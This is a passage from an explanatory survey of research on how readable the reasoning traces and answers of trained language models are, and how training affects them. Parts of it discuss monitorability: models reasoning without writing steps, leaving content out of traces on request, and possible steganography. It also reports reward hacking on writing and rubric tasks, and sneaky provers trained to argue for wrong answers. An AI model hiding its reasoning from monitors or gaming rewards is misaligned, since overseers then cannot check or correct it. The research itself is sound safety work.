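More pretraining in the target language seems to help most. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) tried to teach Qwen3 8B to reason in Japanese using a small set of examples and then GRPO with a language reward. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. A version further pretrained on Japanese text switched to Japanese within a few hundred steps and eventually used it in every trace, even for English questions.

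At best, this Japanese-reasoning model matched models that reasoned in English, and it did worse on several tests in Japanese. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English. Strangely, about 85% of the model's traces also began with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem. A language reward doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because the question is in correct Japanese.

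In Swahili, an earlier attempt with a language reward kept the model's outputs in Swahili but reduced its mathematics accuracy from 14.0% to less than 4%, as Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, report. They used a different reward, which also compares the trace with a worked solution:

R = g · (0.25 · s + 0.5 · c)

Here g is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, s measures how closely the wording of the trace matches a Swahili reference solution, and c is 1 if the answer is correct. A 14-billion-parameter model with further pretraining on African languages scored 79.2% on a Swahili mathematics test after fine-tuning on about 2,300 translated problems and then training with this reward. The ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored about 66% after the same two steps.

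GPT-4o scored 68.0% on the same test, partly because it often broke the required answer format. But in a blind comparison, two of the researchers, both native Swahili speakers, preferred GPT-4o's solutions overall. Rewarding a model for resembling a reference solution can keep it in Swahili, but that reward is a limited guide to which explanations Swahili readers will prefer.

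## Surveys of unreadable reasoning in released models

Language mixing is the easiest fault in a reasoning trace to count, but R1-Zero-style training could also produce text that makes no sense in any language. Several researchers have looked for such text in released models. These surveys cover many models at little cost, including some far stronger than a university could train. But released models differ in many ways at once, and a researcher who rents one from a hosting company can't be sure the company runs it correctly.

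### Fourteen reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested the legibility of traces from 14 reasoning models. To test R1, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, and removed the answer choices to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored the traces, with higher scores for text that was harder to read.

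R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray characters from other languages in their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models wrote noticeably clearer reasoning. Among models with similar training, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility fell as questions got harder. If harder questions generally had this effect, people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would understand the least of it on the hardest tasks.

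Jose also tested whether the garbled text helped the models reach their answers. He cut each trace off where its illegibility passed a threshold and had the model answer from the remaining text. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the models were using the illegible parts.

The drop is hard to interpret by itself because cutting a trace also removes any clear reasoning that follows the garbled passage. A model forced to answer halfway through a problem would do worse even if its reasoning up to that point had been clear. Comparing the drop with the loss from cutting clear traces at the same depth would make it easier to interpret.

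Jose discusses several possible causes of the garbling. One is steganography, in which a model hides information in text that looks meaningless. Another is vestigial tokens, which serve no purpose but survive because training reinforced them. GRPO could easily produce these, since it gives every token in a correct response the same credit. A third possibility is some other artifact of training.

### The rerun on another host

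R1's illegibility may not need any of these explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 often and found its traces long but fluent. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist argues that the garbled examples, such as "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", came from a badly configured server. According to nostalgebraist, hosts can easily set R1 up incorrectly, and it then produces this kind of random-looking text.

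Jose had accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting open models. Every request in the main R1 test had gone to one company, Targon, according to the logs. Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita, and the same judge.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
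| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The judge faulted those three for repetition, awkward phrasing and chemical notation. Jose's paper puts the share of very illegible traces at 29.4%, which is higher than in the table, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data.

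The accuracy scores help settle which host was at fault. Jose had earlier suspected that the hosts with clean traces were running a compressed copy of R1, with its parameters rounded to save memory. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit rounding, and the model on Novita gave better answers, which a more damaged copy would be unlikely to do.

The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, with a mean illegibility of 7 or more. On those questions, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon and 48% on Novita. Some of this improvement would probably have appeared in any second run, because nostalgebraist chose the questions by how badly the first run went.

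The comparison has no perfect reference because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service. Nostalgebraist also tried Microsoft's Azure, but many of its responses had no final answer, apparently because they ran out of space during the reasoning.

### What is left of the finding

Jose replied in the comments that the rerun was convincing. He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have compared the model's accuracy across hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He had also heard from others that the judge gave bad scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow, but he thought this was a smaller problem.

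Jose did defend one part of the argument against Nostalgebraist, who had taken the low accuracy of garbled traces as evidence that garbling did not help the model reach the right answer. Jose replied that garbled reasoning could be worse than clear reasoning and still better than none, and that a model able to use text its monitors can't read would be a concern in either case. In one of his experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall. Nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction but suspected that the gibberish from Targon was useless by either standard.

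A post by lbernick, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it.

There is therefore no longer good evidence that R1 often produces gibberish when it runs properly. Bad hosting could also produce the study's link between difficulty and illegibility by itself, because models write longer traces on hard questions and a faulty server is more likely to disrupt a long response. Jose's finding that the final answers were coherent fits this explanation less well, since Nostalgebraist says that bad hosting can garble answers as well as traces. However, the answers are much shorter, so there is less text in which something can go wrong.

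R1-Zero is a different case because nobody has reported rerunning Jose's test on it, and Jose's scores for it are unreliable until someone does. Separate evidence of its poor readability comes from DeepSeek, which had already reported the problem and presumably ran its own model correctly. There is still no trustworthy figure for how often R1-Zero writes nonsense, as opposed to switching languages or laying out its reasoning badly.

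Jose thinks the results for QwQ probably depend less on the host, but he is not confident. Illegible reasoning also occurs in OpenAI's models. According to nostalgebraist, o3's traces on GPQA questions begin in an odd but readable style and soon become incomprehensible.

### Why Claude's traces were clearer

In the abstract, Jose reports that Claude's traces were more legible but doesn't explain why. Preference training does not separate the legible models from the illegible ones in this survey, so the difference can't simply be credited to human feedback. Of the three models that Jose singled out as illegible, R1 had preference training, Alibaba built QwQ-32B on a chat model that had been through it, and only R1-Zero had none.

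Hosting may explain part of the difference. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameters, so the independent companies that run open models can't misconfigure Claude. Some developers also hide the trace and show users a summary, which would look orderly even if the reasoning was messy. This would affect only the Claude versions whose traces Anthropic summarises.

If the difference is real, it could come from fine-tuning on readable traces, a reward applied to the trace, less reinforcement learning, or an indirect effect of preference training on final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so rewarding attractive answers can change the trace even if nobody grades it. They also expect that more reinforcement learning may make traces less readable.

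Outsiders can't choose between these explanations, because companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models. Even with full disclosure, the comparison would be difficult, because Claude and R1 were trained from different base models with different example answers and rewards, and surveys can examine only the finished models. DeepSeek's five checkpoints have gaps, but they all came from one base model.

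### Traces that help a weaker reader

A judge that looks for gibberish will miss a trace that reads well but skips important steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measure something closer to the two combined. They give a weak model part of a strong model's trace and check whether it can finish the problem. Sullivan and Koller's test of legibility was similar, but measured whether a reader could predict the trained model's answer, right or wrong.

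The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on 5,000 contest mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Each reader saw longer and longer portions of a correct trace and had up to 1,024 tokens to continue the reasoning. The main score, transfer utility, is the reader's average accuracy over all these portions:

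TU = (1/|X|) · Σ μ(x), summed over the portions x in X

where μ(x) is the reader's accuracy after the first x percent of the trace. Suppose a reader gets 30% of problems right after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it. The score is 60%. If the trace leaves the decisive step to the end, so that the accuracies are 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, the score is only 30%.

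| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral Small (Mistral) | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning 32B (Nvidia) | 58% | 2 | 12 |
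| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models and the most concise ones help weak readers least. GPT-OSS-120B fits, with the highest accuracy and the second-lowest transfer utility. But Kimi K2 and R1, the most accurate models apart from OpenAI's two, rank first and third in transfer utility. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with a narrow margin of error, but the ranks in the table give only about −0.17. Twelve models from seven developers are also too few to establish a general trade-off.

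Transfer utility is more clearly related to trace length, with a correlation of 0.68, and the models with the longest traces take most of the top places. Nvidia's model averaged 5,716 tokens per trace and Gemma 3 12B averaged 686. The ranking stays similar after a statistical correction for length (a correlation of 0.73 with the original ranking), so length isn't the whole explanation. The ranking also stays similar when the researchers exclude the parts of a trace that already contain the answer.

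This result makes R1's wordiness look less like a defect. R1 repeats itself and goes back over its steps, which a person would find tiresome, but this lets a weak reader start following the reasoning at almost any point. R1's third place also seems inconsistent with the idea that its traces are full of nonsense. The study did not include R1-Zero among its 12 models, so it can't show how much DeepSeek's readable examples contributed to R1's result.

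The score has some practical value for monitoring. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether traces were correct, testing them on both natural mistakes and mistakes that another model had inserted. In mathematics, the monitors' warnings were more reliable for models with high transfer utility. On natural mistakes, Phi-3-Mini reached an F1 score (which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.85 for R1's traces but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared or reversed once the researchers took length into account. Even when a trace is clear, a small model can't catch a false statement about chemistry it doesn't know.

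Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to traces that help a weak reader. They used two general reward models, trained on preferences between answers, and one that grades mathematical reasoning step by step. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, none of the three gave noticeably higher scores to more helpful traces. For individual traces, the correlations between score and helpfulness ranged from about −0.09 to +0.02.

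Adding one of these reward models to the training of reasoning traces would therefore not reward this kind of legibility. People may still prefer it, since the two general reward models were trained mainly to compare finished answers, and Roytburg and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the traces. A human reader might rank Gemma's short traces above Kimi's long ones.

### Which stage of training changes the trace

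Developers can compare their own models at different stages, which outsiders usually can't. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two properties that make traces less useful for monitoring: the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, and controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what the trace should contain. If a model can leave a topic out of its trace on request, it might also be able to leave out reasoning to avoid detection.

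A model's ability to reason without writing and its controllability come from different parts of training. Models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with how well its fine-tuned version reasons without writing.

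Better pretraining threatens what Emmons and colleagues call coverage, because a model that can do more of the work internally needs to write less of it in the trace. The sentences it does write may still be clear. This loss of coverage would affect both R1-Zero-style models and ordinary chat models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the same trend in models that it tests before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

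*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The best earlier model in the tests had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces when told to, though they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. These results are for finished models, so they don't show which stage of training produced these abilities.

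The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. In an earlier OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, researchers told 13 reasoning models, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. The frontier models obeyed in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer.

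That study included one of the Olmo 3 models with R1-Zero-style training, the version trained on mathematics. Its control over its reasoning traces fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. This resembles R1-Zero's loss on IFEval and may have the same cause, since rewarding correct answers does not train a model to keep following instructions about form. The loss is a drawback for users, but OpenAI regards it as reassuring for safety, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

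OpenAI's later finding that reinforcement learning can increase control doesn't necessarily contradict this, because training on mathematics alone is much narrower than the training of a commercial model, which may also reward following instructions. Neither study measures how easy a trace is to read. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning and can edit its trace at will could still write clear prose. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability.

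### Hard constructions in final answers

Users have complained that the answers of recent chat models are getting harder to understand, even though human feedback should have its clearest effect on those answers, since they are what raters judge. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) looked for constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading.

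| Construction | Example from a model |
|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" |

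The researchers also counted pairs of words that never occur together in a large sample of comparable text. The 14 models included four of Anthropic's Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, two strong open models from China, and small Llama and Olmo models at different stages of training. The chat models held conversations on ten everyday topics with a simulated user, and the nine strongest also fixed bugs in five software projects. All 14 models wrote essays for seven school assignments, and the researchers compared these essays with 2,934 good ones by American students.

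All nine of the strongest models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most of them also stacked more nouns, used more relative clauses without "that", and put related words farther apart. The comparison for conversation is a little unfair, because the human text was film and television subtitles, which have to be quick to read. The student essays are a better match, and the models' habits were generally less pronounced on those assignments.

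As a second test, the researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so if a construction becomes rarer, the model had chosen it over a plainer alternative. After translation, nearly all the strong models' texts had fewer rare word pairs, and most had fewer lifeless subjects and nouns used as verbs. However, translation tends to make any text plainer, including text written by people, so the size of the change partly reflects the method.

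The small models help narrow down the cause. The effects were absent or small in both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had gone through preference training, so preference training doesn't always produce this style. In the Olmo 3 family, the effects grew from the base model to Instruct to Think, whose prose was about as hard to read as that of the frontier models.

This is evidence that something after pretraining makes the prose harder to read, but it isn't enough to attribute the effect to one stage. Instruct and Think both went through all three stages of tuning, with different data at each. The Allen Institute has published the intermediate checkpoints and the RL-Zero versions. Running the same counts on those would be a much better test than adding more commercial models.

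Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is pressure to fit more information into fewer words. Human language evolved for listeners with limited memory, whereas a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the text. Preference training has usually encouraged longer answers, so they think verifiable rewards are the more likely source of the compression.

To test whether such pressure could have this effect, they trained a small Qwen chat model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had a shorter and a longer correct version, for example without and with the word "that", and longer outputs earned less reward. Without a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the model came to choose the short version more than 98% of the time in the two trained constructions where "that" is optional, whereas people use both versions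 depending on the context. The model also shifted towards the short version in similar constructions it had not been trained on, but in only one of four unrelated ones. With a drift penalty (β = 0.04), the change was more gradual.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar. It is not known whether developers of frontier models apply enough of this pressure to explain their models' prose. Dropping "that" is also a mild fault. Clark and colleagues measured constructions associated with difficulty, but they did not test whether readers understood these texts less well.

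Still, the counts suggest that preference training is not enough to keep answers readable. The small chat models certainly had this training, and the commercial ones almost certainly did, yet several of them write answers that people find hard to read. Raters may not penalise dense sentences if the answer is correct and looks expert, or later training may undo what the model learned from their ratings.

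Developers can apparently reduce the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower counts than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of those 19 the difference was larger than the margins of error. Anthropic could have achieved this with more human feedback, better example answers, a weaker length penalty or an automatic reward for plain style, but it is impossible to tell which from the two models' outputs.

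## Training models to be readable without human raters

If a program or another model could identify text that people can follow, a developer could reward readability without hiring human raters. DeepSeek did this for one narrow property by rewarding a model for keeping to one language. OpenAI tried something more ambitious six months before R1-Zero came out. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, then tested whether people could check them too.

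### How a prover-verifier game works

The strong model is called the prover and the weak one the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues took both from the GPT-4 family, and in their main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems were school word problems with known answers. A prompt gives the prover one of two roles. The "helpful" prover should solve the problem, and the "sneaky" prover should argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Each round of training has four steps:

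1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers and learns to score the correct ones higher. The answer key supplies the labels.
2. The prover writes new solutions in both roles, and the verifier scores them.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that score well, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that score well.
4. Both models go back to their starting parameters, and the newest solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

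In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. A correct but baffling solution therefore gets −1, whereas it would have received full credit under R1-Zero's rewards.

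The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from relying on appearances. A verifier that only saw honest attempts might learn that tidy solutions are usually right, and the prover could then score well by writing tidy solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a game without roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score. The verifier became harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions from later rounds. That result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

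### The legibility tax

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover on correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the problem in several ways, and were mostly unintelligible late in training. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged the starting model's solutions but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

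This is the most direct evidence that answer-only rewards can make text harder for people to check, since most of the studies described so far used language models as readers. However, the contractors had a strict time limit, so some of their trouble may have come from having too much to read.

In the prover-verifier game, accuracy and legibility improved together. By the end, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained on answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. The difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a developer gives up to get solutions a weaker reader can check.

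Kirchner and colleagues got readable text without human feedback, since nobody rated solutions during training. Their task was easier than DeepSeek's because they had first lightly fine-tuned the prover on mathematics that included human-written derivations, so the game had to preserve a readable style that already existed. A prover without this fine-tuning went through a similar course of training, but that comparison covered accuracy and verifier scores, not how readable humans found the solutions.

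The method also needs a suitable size gap between the prover and the verifier. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover, training was unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. The solutions were accurate but illegible when the two models were the same size. Every round of training uses an answer key, so the method can't be used for essays or advice.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax came partly from using the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kim and Lee instead trained one model, based on Llama 2 7B Chat, for accuracy alone, and a second to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The second model had to keep the original answer.

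| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Same solutions after rewriting | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax disappeared, but the last row probably makes the original tax look larger than it was. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may be a main cause of its low score. They also ran no test with human readers, so they showed only that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can check the rewritten solutions.

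A rewritten solution may also justify its answer with reasoning the first model never used, because Kim and Lee call a solution faithful if it reaches the same answer. This may not matter to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right, but someone who monitors the model for bad intentions needs the original reasoning, which is still hard to read. The explanations that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for R1-Zero's traces could have the same limitation.

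*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a later development of the game, in which "self-proving models" must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier of each answer during use as well as training. It also points out that most work on checking a model's outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, though human reviewers do.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

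A solution can convince a checker even if the model never used it to find the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore measure separately whether a reasoning trace is verifiable and whether it is causally important to the model's answer.

The first is causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare its confidence in its eventual answer with its confidence after the full trace:

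CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p_k is the probability of the eventual answer after k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If p_k is 0.9 before the reasoning starts and stays there, CIR is 0. If p_k is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

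The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o mini then tries to work it out from the trace, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't, since a complete trace should make the question unnecessary. The test is lenient because a trace can skip steps and still pass.

Yu and colleagues trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18, so on those the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to reason. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning scored about 5 points higher than the one trained to reason. Where at least one measure ended high, the model trained to reason scored about 18 points higher.

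Unlike R1-Zero's traces, these were easy to read but had little content. One gave a general plan for rotating a matrix without carrying out any of the steps. On one number puzzle, a Llama model's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its prompt. The Qwen model's traces declined even though it had already been through preference training as a chat model.

Despite the decline elsewhere, both measures reliably rose on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Traces apparently stay useful when the model can't solve the problem without them. This is reassuring for contest mathematics, the main subject of R1-Zero-style training, but less so for easier tasks.

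Fine-tuning the model on a few examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzles on which both measures had ended near zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step traces for them, and fine-tuned the model on the traces without the answers. They then ran the same reinforcement learning.

| Example traces | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
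| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended near 30% without examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. Zeng and colleagues had found that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning hurt, but their examples taught the model to answer briefly, while the examples here taught it to write out every step. These examples probably also taught the model how to solve the puzzles, so the gain in accuracy isn't all due to better traces.

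The researchers also tried rewarding the two properties directly, by adding either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The model could have raised SR merely by repeating the question in its trace, so they removed paraphrases of the question and measured again, and found that SR had still improved.

These rewards had drawbacks, though none as large as Kirchner and colleagues' legibility tax. Accuracy rose more slowly at first with the CIR reward, and the wording of the traces was less rich than after fine-tuning. The SR reward requires calls to another company's model throughout training, so the researchers halved the number of attempts per problem and could not afford to repeat the run. Neither reward reliably helped on puzzles the model could almost never solve. GPT-4o mini both gave the SR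 reward and measured the result, so the gain may partly reflect what suits that model in particular.

### Model judges for writing and general help

A developer can use a model to judge emails, stories and meal plans, which have no answer key. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained base models on 7,500 real user requests to reason before responding, with a reward model scoring the response. They also tested the Qwen2.5 7B model that Zeng and colleagues had trained on mathematics alone, which lets readers compare the two kinds of reward.

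| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −68.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 36.7 |
| Verifiable rewards only | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| Reward model only | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 |
| Official chat version | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |

WildBench, a test on real users' requests, is scored from −100 to 100, and the other tests from 0 to 100. Surprisingly, training only on mathematics problems (second row) brought the base model close to the official chat version on AlpacaEval and past it on creative writing. As with the MMLU gains described earlier, most of this improvement must come from learning to answer the request and stop. The reward model then added about 17 points on WildBench and 19 on AlpacaEval, but less than one on creative writing.

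The two models had different training data and prompts, so the comparison is rough. The judges were language models, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. Results also depend heavily on the choice of reward model. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using a strong reward model led to a WildBench score of 40.9, while using a weaker one led to −5.9.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge that, for each pair of texts, writes down principles suited to the request, criticises both texts and scores them from 0 to 10. In training, the base model writes a group of texts, one is picked at random as the reference, and each of the others earns +1 if the judge scores it higher than the reference and −1 if not. This method resisted reward hacking better than an ordinary reward model did. A common form of reward hacking in writing tasks is to append a long explanation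 of how well the text meets the user's wishes.

Another option is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a model checks one by one. The reward is then a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y)

where c_j is 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion j, and the weights w_j add up to 1. A letter of complaint that states the fault (weight 0.5) and asks for a refund (0.3) but runs over a page (0.2) would earn 0.8. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, a match with the answer key.

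Rubrics can also catch errors that an answer key misses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical solution even when the answer is right. It also cites an experiment in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. But models learn to exploit rubrics too. In early trials for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models sometimes wrote an overview of the response they were supposed to give instead of giving it.

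### Whose standard a model judge applies

One can object that people still set the standard when a model judge replaces paid raters, because human judgment still reaches the judge indirectly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that all reward models depend on human labels or on models that simulate them.

The objection is right for writing and general help. Bhaskar and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preference data. Jia and colleagues trained their judge to agree with recorded preferences, and kept a sample critique only if it favoured the recorded winner whichever text came first. Written principles also carry preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the principles in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on a model's judgments, are specific enough to contain some of their designers'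 preferences, whereas instructions to human raters are often too vague to do so.

This objection is much weaker against rewards for checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues used an answer key to train their verifier to judge which solutions were correct, and CIR depends only on the trained model's own probabilities. Neither reward includes human approval, although the models still learned language from text written by people.

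Model judges also reproduce human preferences less accurately than the objection assumes. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests judges on pairs of texts for which the human preference is known. Three commercial models matched the human preference 57 to 61% of the time, and a judge trained to write and apply rubrics matched it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People disagree about writing too, so 100% is not a realistic target, but the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another more than 63% of the time.

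Rubrics that people write don't necessarily fix this. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics written by people did about as well as chance at predicting which of two research reports readers would prefer. Rubrics written for each request by a model trained on readers' preferences were right about 65% of the time. Judges also have biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models and found that their values differed depending on their base model.

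The differences between human and AI feedback may not matter on some tasks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a study of summarization and helpful dialogue in which people had no significant preference between models trained on human feedback and models trained on AI feedback. It adds that part of the benefit of AI feedback may come from using a judge stronger than the model being trained.

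*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the aim is to help a reader understand something. The researchers asked people to decide whether a short online post came from a person or from GPT-5.4. A model gave them hints about what to look for, but no verdict. With hints from untrained models, people were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained Qwen3.6 27B to write hints in four ways and tested the results on 693 people.

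The most successful method used 21,263 earlier decisions by volunteers to predict which hints would lead people to the right answer, and rewarded the model for producing such hints. People who saw the resulting hints were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% when a language model simulated the volunteers' decisions. Training on a model judge's preferences gave 51.0%, no better than no training. Rewarding the model for identifying the author itself also did worse than using simulated decisions.

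The model was a poor stand-in for a volunteer because it was too capable. In that role, it identified the author 76.4% of the time, so it was little help in judging which hints a person would need. Kirchner and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a weak verifier. The model judge also favoured hints suggesting a human author in over 83% of cases, even when GPT-5.4 had written the post.

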